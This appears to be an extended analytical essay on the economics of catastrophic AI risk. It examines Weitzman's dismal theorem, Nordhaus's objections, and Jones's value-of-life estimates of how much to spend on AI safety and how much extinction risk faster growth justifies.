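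The derivation also has a gap. Perrier first assumes that the excess needed for a given loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but then derives an excess that grows with the loss. The shrinking version would produce a power law from almost any distribution of the parameter, but it requires losses to be unlimited right at the threshold and smaller beyond it. It is hard to see why AI would behave like that. Perrier has no data to choose between the two versions.

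Carpenter and colleagues start with scenarios instead. They take their method from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would then update its estimate of the total risk, publish it and start on another story.

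The gain comes from counting harms that analysts would otherwise overlook. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, for an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Analysts with only a 20 percent chance of thinking of it would, on average, count $1 billion of that loss. Scenario writers may exaggerate, so Carpenter and colleagues separate scenario writing from underwriting, which leaves underwriters free to assign a frightening story a very low probability.

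But their mathematics cannot show whether AI's tail is fat. They assume that the average loss is finite and that losses have a moment generating function, which rules out a fat tail on Weitzman's definition. They also assume risk neutrality, so losing a dollar matters equally at any level of wealth, whereas the dismal theorem depends on it mattering more and more as people get poorer. They give no loss figures for AI, and underwriters could not check their estimates because no such catastrophe has ever happened. The method is more promising as a way to raise k, since people writing a detailed story have to specify what would have to go wrong and where someone could intervene.

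### Does the fat tail come from the prior?

A serious objection to this case is that the fat tail may come entirely from the analyst's choice of prior, since none of this work finds one in facts about AI. The forecast depends more on that choice when there are fewer observations. Weitzman's prior, s^(−k), is not a probability distribution on its own, because its weights add up to infinity, and it yields a forecast only once some data arrive. An analyst who adopts it for AI, with almost no relevant data, has largely assumed the fat tail.

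If the forecaster in the worked example is sure that s cannot exceed 2, the price falls from 107 to about 4, with the three observations and the floor of 0.001 unchanged. This cap removes only 0.4 percent of the weight on possible spreads. At a spread of 2, a fall of one standard deviation would leave people with 14 percent of today's consumption. A cap of 1 removes 3 percent of the weight and lowers the price to about 1.5.

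Weitzman's defenders can reply that a thin tail also depends on a choice of prior. An analyst who uses a bell curve with a known spread is claiming to know s exactly. One who caps s at 2 is claiming that no AI system could multiply an error or an attack beyond a certain point, and ought to explain why. Weitzman's prior at least rests on the principle that decisions should not depend on the units of measurement.

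This reply is a strong argument against treating a thin tail as the neutral default, but it does not show that the tail is fat. Scale invariance describes the beliefs of somebody who knows nothing about s, whereas people know that AI runs on hardware its operators can switch off and needs electricity and supply chains that humans maintain. Whether these facts justify a cap depends on whether they would still hold for a system far more capable than today's. Testing whether safeguards fail together and whether operators can stop a spreading failure would therefore do more to settle the question than another survey of experts.

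## Objections from climate economists and Weitzman's replies

Nordhaus accepted that the dismal theorem follows from its assumptions. He disputed whether those assumptions describe climate change, or much else. To organise the argument, Nordhaus sorted problems into three classes according to what happens when analysts include rarer and rarer events:

- **Tail irrelevance:** the answer hardly changes.
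- **Weak tail dominance:** the answer changes a lot but eventually settles.
- **Strong tail dominance:** the answer never settles, so there is no best policy.

Most of Nordhaus's objections are to strong tail dominance, which the dismal theorem describes. Several of them do not refute weak tail dominance, which can matter a great deal in practice. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is at most 5 percent. He found that such outcomes account for about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change, a result that involves no infinities. Most of the dangers that people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by this definition.

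### The asteroid and the infinite price

Under CRRA with η above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this had absurd consequences. A society with this utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid whether the chance of impact was 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Actual spending on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids was perhaps $4 million a year, according to Reason magazine. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as health economists do with the risk of an individual death.

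Minus infinity is also an odd value for extinction, because the formula describes living people who have nothing, and extinction leaves nobody alive. An analyst could instead count extinction as the loss of all the well-being people would otherwise have had. That loss is enormous, but it is finite if the future is finite.

Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but he pointed out that Nordhaus used the same utility function, with η = 2, in his own climate model. If the function gives implausible results at the extremes, then Nordhaus's results also depend on a choice that nobody can check there. This is a fair reply to Nordhaus, but it does not justify the infinite price.

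A floor on consumption removes the absurdity. Deflecting the asteroid would cost 10 percent of a year's output in a $100 trillion world economy. With λ at 1,000 and η at 2, society would pay this only if the chance of impact exceeded about 1 in 9,000.

Nordhaus also used his list of other possible catastrophes to argue against the theorem. Reason quoted him as warning that anyone who accepted it would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman called this guilt by association, since the other dangers do not make the climate risk smaller.

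The asteroid objection applies fully to AI. If extinction had an infinite cost, any spending on AI safety would be justified, however small the risk. But so would any spending on developing an AI that might deflect asteroids, and we couldn't use that infinite cost to rank the two.

### A ceiling on the uncertain quantity

Strong tail dominance also disappears if the uncertain quantity has a finite upper limit. Nordhaus cited *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), by Christopher Costello, Michael Neubert and colleagues, for a rigorous proof. He thought such limits were realistic because most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics rather than from the kind of sample of outcomes used in Weitzman's model.

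Nordhaus looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity in the ice core from Vostok, in Antarctica, which records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two move closely together, both because carbon dioxide warms the planet and because a warmer planet releases carbon dioxide. A simple regression of temperature on the logarithm of carbon dioxide attributes the whole relationship to the first effect, so it overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and can serve as a ceiling. Nordhaus's estimate was about 13°C, or 10.8°C after he adjusted for stronger warming near the poles. He suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at around 12°C.

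The ice-core data come from a colder world, so the regression could miss a feedback that begins only in a hotter climate. Weitzman noted that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had passed 390 by the time he wrote.

The ceiling is also too high to be reassuring. On Weitzman's power-law curve, only 0.8 percent of the probability lies above 12°C, so cutting the curve off there removes little of the risk. He cited an estimate that warming of 11 to 12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, the heat could kill a person in about six hours. He had also argued that a limit on temperature would not limit the loss of welfare, which could be as large as the value of civilisation.

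AI risk has no equivalent of the ice-core record of past climates. The only obvious upper limit on the harm is human extinction, which is the outcome in dispute.

### Why a fat tail is not enough

Whether the price is infinite depends on risk aversion (η) as well as on the tail. Nordhaus showed this with a simpler model in which consumption itself follows a power law near zero, so that the probability of consumption falling below c shrinks as c^a. Each halving of c then divides the probability by 2^a and multiplies marginal utility by 2^η. If a is 3 and η is 2, the probability falls by a factor of eight while marginal utility rises by a factor of four, so each further halving adds less to the price.

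More exactly, the probability density near zero is proportional to c^(a−1). Multiplying by marginal utility, c^(−η), gives c^(a−1−η). The integral of this down to zero is finite only if

a > η

Expected utility is less demanding and is finite whenever a > η − 1.

Nordhaus stated the condition in terms of the exponent of the density, which is one less than a. His first example sets η at 2.5 and the density exponent at 1.5, so a is also 2.5 and the example is exactly on the boundary. He mistakenly described both expected utility and expected marginal utility as finite. Expected marginal utility is infinite in this case, because the integral of 1/c down to zero is infinite. This mistake does not affect his general point.

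Weitzman's theorem does not need this condition because its power law is in the logarithm of consumption. In his model, the chance of falling below c shrinks more slowly than c^a for any positive a, so the price is infinite for any positive η. Nordhaus identified this form of the tail as a further important assumption. Whether the power law is in consumption or in its logarithm therefore matters more than the exact value of η, and the theorem's mathematics cannot show which is correct.

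A power law in AI losses would make the tail dominate only if it described how little consumption is left, rather than how many dollars are lost, and had an exponent no greater than η.

### What economic disasters reveal

Nordhaus then tried to measure the tail. He collected data on output per head for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and examined changes over 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. Output per head fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of these periods and by more than half in 1.1 percent. Wars and oil markets caused most of the worst cases. The largest fall was in Liberia, where output per head dropped 89 percent between 1984 and 1994.

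He estimated an exponent of 4.22 for all the disasters and 2.36 for falls of more than 70 percent, and concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem. However, he overstated the margin because he compared these exponents with the condition for the density, when they describe the chance of exceeding a given loss and so correspond to a. He wrote that with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the price to be infinite, but the correct threshold is 3.

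His conclusion still holds at η = 2, though only narrowly for the worst disasters. The estimate of 2.36 has a standard error of 0.75, and Nordhaus warned that his overlapping periods make such errors look too small. A separate estimate from the 30 largest disasters was 2.31. At η = 3, which is hardly extreme, both estimates would imply an infinite price.

Fitting a power law to consumption also rules out the kind of tail Weitzman had in mind. A power law in consumption is an exponential tail in log consumption, which is thin by his definition. If the true tail were fatter, the estimated exponent should keep falling as the disasters get worse. It does fall, from 4.22 to 2.36, but this is weak evidence because only four countries on Nordhaus's list lost 70 percent or more of their output, and the most extreme observations are all from Liberia.

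Extrapolating from these figures to the end of civilisation is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the exponent. Starting from the 1.1 percent of periods in which output fell by more than half, an exponent of 4.22 implies about a 1 in 1.3 billion chance that output falls to 1 percent of its initial level. An exponent of 2.36 implies a chance of about 1 in 900,000, which is more than a thousand times as likely.

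Nordhaus defended the comparison by arguing that wars and droughts test many of the same things as a climate shock, including a society's ability to adapt and its access to trade and aid. He doubted that climate change could do as much economic damage as the Second World War or a genocide. But even the worst national disaster leaves the rest of the world able to send food and take in refugees. Liberia also kept about 11 percent of its output, well above the 1 percent floor that Weitzman derived from the value of life.

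Output per head is a poor measure of extinction because it does not count deaths. The deadliest event on Nordhaus's list of natural disasters, a flood in China in 1959, killed two million people, yet he recorded growth in output per head of about 6 percent over the following decade. Data like these could help to estimate the damage from an AI-driven economic crisis in one country, but they are of little use for a catastrophe that reaches every country at once.

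### Combining the climate studies

Weitzman estimated the tail of climate sensitivity by averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies. Nordhaus objected that this would be correct only if all the studies used exactly the same data. If they are at least partly independent, combining them should give a more precise estimate than a typical study does.

He illustrated this with 10,010 observations of a normal variable, split into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. If the variable has a standard deviation of 1, the 95th percentile for the estimated mean is 0.52 above the true value in the small group and 0.016 above it in the large one. (Nordhaus's own figures are somewhat higher.) Averaging the two gives 0.27, because the 10 observations then count as much as the 10,000, whereas pooling all the observations gives 0.016.

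The average depends heavily on how Weitzman treated one of the 22 studies. That study reported an infinite 95th percentile because its method placed no upper limit on climate sensitivity, and including that figure would have made the average infinite. Weitzman replaced it with 8.2°C, a figure for the same study from elsewhere in the climate panel's report. His median of 6.4°C depends less on such choices. He also noted a bias in the other direction, since the panel had adjusted some distributions to rule out anything above 10°C.

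Weitzman replied that the studies are rival models. If so, the analyst should average their probabilities rather than their percentiles. In Nordhaus's example, treating the two groups as equally credible rival models gives a combined 95th percentile of about 0.41, compared with 0.27 from Weitzman's shortcut. The shortcut can therefore understate the tail when the studies are competing theories and overstate it when they are measurements of the same thing.

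As an alternative, Nordhaus pointed to 18 climate models whose estimates averaged 3.2°C with a standard deviation of 0.7°C. If that spread captured all the uncertainty, 10°C would be more than nine standard deviations above the average. But he acknowledged that the models have similar structures, so they could share mistakes.

This objection matters less for AI, where there are few quantitative studies to combine. Treating experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe as measurements with independent errors would produce false precision.

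### A theorem with no policy in it

The theorem puts a value on consumption in a dangerous future, but it includes no action that would make that future less dangerous. Nordhaus argued that a cost-benefit analysis has to compare outcomes with and without a policy, and that the tail may matter much less to this comparison than to the outcomes themselves. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence, however destructive they are. Similarly, if a policy adds the same amount of utility whatever the climate does, the uncertain part of utility is the same with and without the policy, so it cancels out.

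How much consumption society would give up to reduce the same extinction risk depends heavily on the size of the reduction. Suppose extinction has a 1 percent chance, with λ at 1,000 and η at 2. Society would give up about 91 percent of its consumption to eliminate the risk, about 9 percent to remove a hundredth of it, and about 1 percent to remove a thousandth.

Horowitz and Lange found that the best amount to spend on protection is finite, but they limited this result to situations where the stochastic discount factor applies. It is hard to see how the result could cover extinction. Weitzman observed that people cannot "short the planet", meaning they cannot hold an investment that pays out when the whole world economy collapses. Extinction would also leave nobody to receive the payout.

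In Weitzman's power-law curve for climate change, policy affects the tail because the chance of extreme warming depends on the concentration at which greenhouse gases settle. But Weitzman accepted that it may be hard to put a precise value on settling at 500 parts per million rather than 600, because that value depends on assumptions about extreme damage.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about how much has to go wrong before policy matters. Nordhaus defined a catastrophe as a fall in world consumption per head to less than half of today's level. According to Reason, his model produced one only if climate sensitivity was 10°C, severe damage set in quickly at 3°C of warming, and nobody acted. Weitzman replied that the total probability of an enormous loss by any route, including routes the model leaves out, mattered more than this particular combination.

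For the AI version of the argument, the lack of a policy is a more serious problem than the other objections. Climate economists can at least relate emissions to concentrations, and concentrations to the probability of extreme warming. There is no accepted estimate of how much safety testing, licensing or a pause in development would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Without one, a government cannot work out how much to spend on any of them, even if the probability of extinction is high.

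### Removing the infinity

In his 2011 article, Weitzman called the infinity a "side show". Economists could remove it by changing the utility function, capping the loss, cutting off the distribution or choosing a different prior, but he argued that his worry about arbitrary bounds applies to all four.

Weitzman illustrated the problem using the value of a life. Studies of Americans' behaviour suggest a value of about $10 million per life, or 200 years of average income, twice the ratio he had used in 2009. At 800 parts per million, his power-law curve gives roughly a 1 in 20 chance of warming above 10°C. If that meant the death of humanity, a simple calculation implies that each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid it. That sum should be adjusted down because the catastrophe is centuries away, and up because it would kill everyone rather than one person. Weitzman readily admitted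 that the calculation had serious flaws, but argued that nobody has a reliable way to correct them.

The bound can even make the price of a sure unit of future consumption lower under fat tails than under thin ones. In the worked example from the discussion of the theorem, raising the floor to 0.3 gives a price of about 1.6 under the normal distribution and 1.4 under the Student-t.

This reply is persuasive against the view that a finite answer is automatically reliable. But it does not show that every bound gives a different answer. In the worked example with 22 observations, all three floors gave nearly the same price. Weitzman accepted this in principle. He wanted economists to try many assumptions about extremes and to respect any conclusion that held up across them, but he did not expect many conclusions about climate change to do so.

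Nordhaus moved some way towards Weitzman's position between draft and publication. In the draft, he concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance. In the published version, he concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Both men thought the tail needed careful study, and they differed mainly over who had to prove that it mattered.

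The choice of bound is harder to avoid for AI than for climate change. An analyst of climate change can learn a good deal by studying losses of 5 or 20 percent of output before having to put a value on the end of civilisation. Much of the concern about AI is about extinction itself, so an analyst of AI risk needs that value from the start.

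## Capping the loss: the value-of-life approach to AI extinction

People put a finite price on the risk of death when they accept higher pay for dangerous work, and governments use such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. If the same figure can cap the loss from extinction, an analyst of AI risk can multiply that loss by the probability of extinction, without needing the dismal theorem. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

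### Willingness to pay to avoid extinction

The cap follows from the floor that Weitzman put under consumption, which he tied to λ, the value-of-life parameter. With death at zero utility and η = 2, utility above the floor is

U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C

Life at today's consumption (C = 1) is therefore worth λ, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above 1 + λ.

If extinction has probability q, expected utility is (1 − q)λ. The most that society would pay to remove the risk is the share w of its consumption that leaves it equally well off:

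1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ

which gives

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

If λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5 percent, qλ is 5 and the formula implies that society would pay five-sixths of its consumption, matching Weitzman's 83 percent. If λ is 100, his rough figure for an individual life, qλ is 0.5 and society would pay 33 percent.

The payment depends only on the product qλ, so a 5 percent risk with λ at 100 justifies the same payment as a 0.5 percent risk with λ at 1,000. The shape of the tail does not enter the calculation, because there are only two outcomes, extinction and life as usual. An analyst might still study the tail to estimate q, but a fat tail and a thin one that give the same q lead to the same payment.

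λ is measured in years of consumption, so the 83 percent is a share of a single year's consumption. If society spreads the payment evenly over T years, the yearly share is qλ/(T + qλ), ignoring discounting. In Weitzman's example, that is 33 percent a year for ten years. The total is larger than for a single payment because giving up a third of a year's consumption hurts much less than giving up nearly all of it.

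### Jones's estimate for AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used the value of life to estimate a budget for AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, modelled a typical American who faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of T years. Until then, she can spend part of her income to reduce it. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival it could buy. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

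s / (1 − s) = ε · δ · v

where δ is the risk of extinction, ε is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of her remaining life relative to her consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Taking 0.01 for ε and 1 percent for δ as cautious guesses, Jones got a share of about 1.8 percent.

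Jones's full model has a baseline risk of 1 percent and a period of ten years. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He reduces the value of life to about 120 years of consumption to account for discounting and the ten years before the danger arrives, and he gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

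The table shows how this optimum changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Optimum | High value | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |

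Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, as the product rule implies. Optimal spending is below 15.8 percent both when spending is less effective, because it reduces the risk too little, and when it is more effective, because less of it is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, cutting either the risk or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its value is enough to make zero spending optimal.

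These results date from March 2025, and Jones has kept to them. The published chapter's abstract makes the same main claims, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reported the same average of just over 8 percent.

### A problem with the units

The optimal spending levels look too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 120 years of income, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income, or roughly a quarter of what it costs.

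The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of income but values a life in single years of consumption. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth only 12 decades. If both are measured in decades, the best choice is to spend nothing in the baseline and in every case in the table. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would also be best in about five in six of the simulations, instead of one in three.

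Jones's conclusion still holds if the risk is larger. Correcting the units divides the value of life by ten, so each level of spending is now optimal at ten times the risk. Optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 percent and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent. The model therefore still supports a very large budget at a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but not at 1 percent, which Jones chose to be conservative.

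Smaller budgets are easier to defend and don't require a full model. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A single payment of $100 billion would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 34,000, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. In Jones's baseline, spending that much achieves only about 40 percent of that reduction. But his curve relating spending to risk is a guess, and the first few safety measures could easily reduce risk by more than it assumes.

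### What the money would buy

The result depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured and which is even less certain than the size of the risk. This was clearer for Covid-19, which Jones used as a benchmark. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP while responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. People responded mostly by staying at home, which they knew would reduce infections. Lashkari observed in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that it is less clear what the investment would be for AI.

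It may not be possible to buy safety separately from AI development. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast developers can proceed. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the work, went further, arguing that the only known method is to slow AI development dramatically. If so, the main sacrifice is the benefits of AI that people would have to give up or wait for. Jones's model leaves this out because it takes future income as given.

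Spending could also increase the risk. In a forum discussion titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one commenter noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it, and worried about what $100 billion a year would do in such a field. Jones's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk.

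### Is extinction worth the sum of individual lives?

Jones values extinction as the sum of the deaths it would cause, but extinction would also prevent future people from existing. He tried giving them a modest weight by adding one future generation as large as the present one and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss and raises his baseline optimum to 29.5 percent. With the units corrected, the optimum with this generation included is about 3 percent, so even limited concern for future people can raise the optimal budget from zero to a large one.

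The cap is much less useful if society cares more about the future. If future people count for 1,000 times as much as those now alive, λ is about 180,000, and society should give up 95 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not be guided by longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, because it can require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Counting only present lives avoids this problem but leaves out the loss of future generations, which many people think is the worst part of extinction.

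American spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower value of life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, estimated that about $3 billion of spending had halved the risk from asteroids, lowering each American's chance of being killed by one over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. If the government thought this was worth exactly what it cost, it valued a life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure for a life ten years from now.

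That is weak evidence of what people care about. Chevalier noted that 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. She suggested that the public may find it hard to judge such small probabilities, and that countries may hope others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both explanations would also apply to AI, and would explain why governments spend less than the value-of-life approach recommends without showing that the recommendation is wrong.

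The cap also applies only to outcomes that kill people. The 2023 survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and people might survive disempowerment. Multiplying the survey's 5 percent by the value of a life treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

### From small risks to large ones

Researchers infer the value of life from choices about small risks, so Weitzman defined λ as a rate of exchange at a risk close to zero. Applying that rate directly to large risks soon gives impossible answers. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person. The formula for w avoids this problem, and with λ at 180, society would pay 64 percent of one year's consumption to eliminate the same risk.

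But that figure depends on η, which is hard to estimate from studies of small risks because willingness to pay is close to qλ for any η when qλ is small. When qλ is large, willingness to pay varies more with η. At qλ = 5, the 83 percent in Weitzman's example falls to 70 percent if η is 3 and rises to about 99 percent if η is close to 1.

The price of a large risk also depends on whether society is paying to remove it or being paid to accept it. With λ at 100 and η at 2, society would give up about half a year's consumption to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. But no amount of extra consumption that year could compensate it for accepting a risk of just over 1 percent, because utility can't rise above 1 + λ. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the amount society would pay to remove it and the amount it would need to accept it are almost the same.

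### How much an uncertain cap can settle

Weitzman's objection to arbitrary bounds applies to λ too. He thought λ for a catastrophe could be known to within an order of magnitude at best, and anything more exact was "false precision".

But willingness to pay is less sensitive to λ than the price in the dismal theorem. In the earlier Student-t example, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the price of a sure unit of future consumption from 5.8 to 107. By the formula above, the same change raises society's willingness to pay to remove the chance of reaching the floor only from about 3 percent to about 7 percent. This is because, with η = 2, the total loss at the floor grows in proportion to λ, while marginal utility there grows roughly with λ².

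Many decisions can be settled even if λ is known only to within a tenfold range. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 percent of one year's consumption. It is worth the money if it removes an extinction risk greater than about 1 in 10,000 when λ is 100, or about 1 in 100,000 when λ is 1,000. At either value, the programme is worth funding if it removes a risk of 1 in 1,000 but not if it removes a risk of 1 in a million. The choice between the two values changes the decision only if the risk removed is between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

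Even there, the analyst can use an average, because expected utility in this model rises linearly with λ. Someone who thinks 100 and 1,000 equally likely should use 550, which gives a willingness to pay of 73 percent in Weitzman's example. The analyst can average over q in the same way. Lashkari asked whether society should be more cautious when probabilities are unknown, for instance by choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible value of q. Weitzman had suggested that the dismal theorem might make such a rule unnecessary, because fat tails already penalise ignorance. Much of that penalty disappears once λ is fixed, so an analyst who wants extra caution has to add it separately.

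Averaging fails if λ has a sufficiently fat tail. If doubling a large value at most halves the chance that λ exceeds it, the average of λ is infinite, and so is the expected loss. An infinite average seems implausible when λ covers only people now alive, since estimates of what they would pay for safety vary widely but have practical limits. It is harder to rule out when λ includes everyone who might ever live.

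## The case that AI's benefits have a heavy tail too

If the main way to make AI safer is to slow it down, as Gans argued, safety mostly means giving up whatever AI would have brought in the meantime. That loss could be enormous, whereas the cost of cutting emissions is fairly predictable because it mainly involves replacing familiar technologies with more expensive ones. Forty years of growth at 2 percent multiplies consumption by 2.2, while growth at 10 percent multiplies it by 55, and AI might also help people live much longer. On this view, an analyst who counts a small chance of extinction also has to count the chance of extraordinary gains.

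### When the upper tail matters

Under CRRA, with Y again the logarithm of consumption, expected utility is

E[U] = E[exp((1 − η)Y)] / (1 − η)

The exponential grows as people get richer if η is below 1, and as they get poorer if η is above 1. If Y follows a Student-t distribution, as in Weitzman's model, both its tails are power laws. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) point out in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* that expected utility then has no finite value unless η is exactly 1. This is because exponential growth outpaces power-law decline. The upper tail makes expected utility plus infinity when η is below 1, and the lower tail makes it minus infinity when η is above 1. At η = 1, utility is Y, and its average is finite if the tail exponent is above 1.

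Expected utility therefore never diverges in both directions at once. With η below 1, ruin lowers utility by only a finite amount. With η above 1, no amount of wealth can raise utility more than 1/(η − 1) above today's level. But Weitzman's price of a sure unit of future consumption depends on marginal utility and is infinite for any positive η. At η = 0.5, the same forecast makes both expected utility and this price infinite.

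The table shows how much utility rises when consumption jumps to 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level. One unit is the utility a year's consumption would provide if every dollar added as much utility as the last one does today.

| Consumption | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 times today's | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times today's | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

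At η = 2, the first tenfold increase delivers 90 percent of everything that wealth could ever add.

Even when η is below 1, the infinite expected utility comes from extremely remote outcomes. In the worked example with three observations, consumption has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of exceeding 1,000 times today's level. At η = 0.5, that chance times the utility gain of 61 is about 0.005. The product does not reach 1 until consumption is about 90 billion times today's level, and limits on energy and materials would presumably stop growth long before that. If consumption itself has a power-law upper tail, expected utility is finite whenever the tail exponent exceeds 1 − η.

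The better argument for counting AI's benefits is that very fast growth may be reasonably likely, which does not require a fat tail.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before his work on safety budgets, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, people choose how many years to use AI, which raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

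The answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(C) = U(C) / (C · U′(C))

Here U′ is marginal utility, and death has a utility of zero. Another year of AI raises consumption by a share g and ends the world with probability δ, so it is worthwhile if v(C) is below g/δ, which is 10 in this case. Jones put v at about 6 for the average American, based on valuing a year of life at $250,000 and yearly consumption of $40,000.

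As people get richer, v rises, and η determines how fast. With log utility (η = 1), v reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's, so people should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. At η = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of 4 percent. At η = 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, when the cumulative risk is 2 percent.

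If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, and the average American should not use AI at all, even with log utility. Jones said he had made up both risk figures, so the model is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions.

Poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them relative to a year of life. At η = 2, anyone who consumes less than about 86 percent of the American average has a v below 5 and would gain from using AI even at a yearly risk of 2 percent. That includes most of the world's population.

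Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or, in a "singularity", immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting, first with mortality unchanged and then with AI halving it.

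| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At η = 2, infinite consumption adds little because utility has a ceiling. In the units of the earlier table, a year of life is worth 6 today and can be worth at most 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a 1 in 7 chance of extinction would cancel the whole gain from infinite consumption. The cutoff in Jones's model is half of that, 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, after discounting.

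### Longer lives

Lower mortality changes the answer much more than faster growth does, because the ceiling does not apply to it. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, while extra consumption adds less and less to each year. In Jones's model, halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent. This makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, so a 25 percent risk of losing the whole stream would cancel the gain.

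At η = 2, halving mortality without any increase in growth would justify accepting a risk of about 26 percent in the same model. Adding 10 percent growth raises this only to 29 percent. So if η is well above 1, the case that AI has an enormous upside depends mostly on medical advances that reduce mortality.

So it matters whether the medical gains depend on the dangerous technology. If safer, narrower AI systems could halve mortality on their own, the extra risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent. Jones assumed that AI would halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and did not model how.

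Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowered the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption at η = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with mortality unchanged, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With mortality halved, the cutoff rose from 30 to 91 percent.

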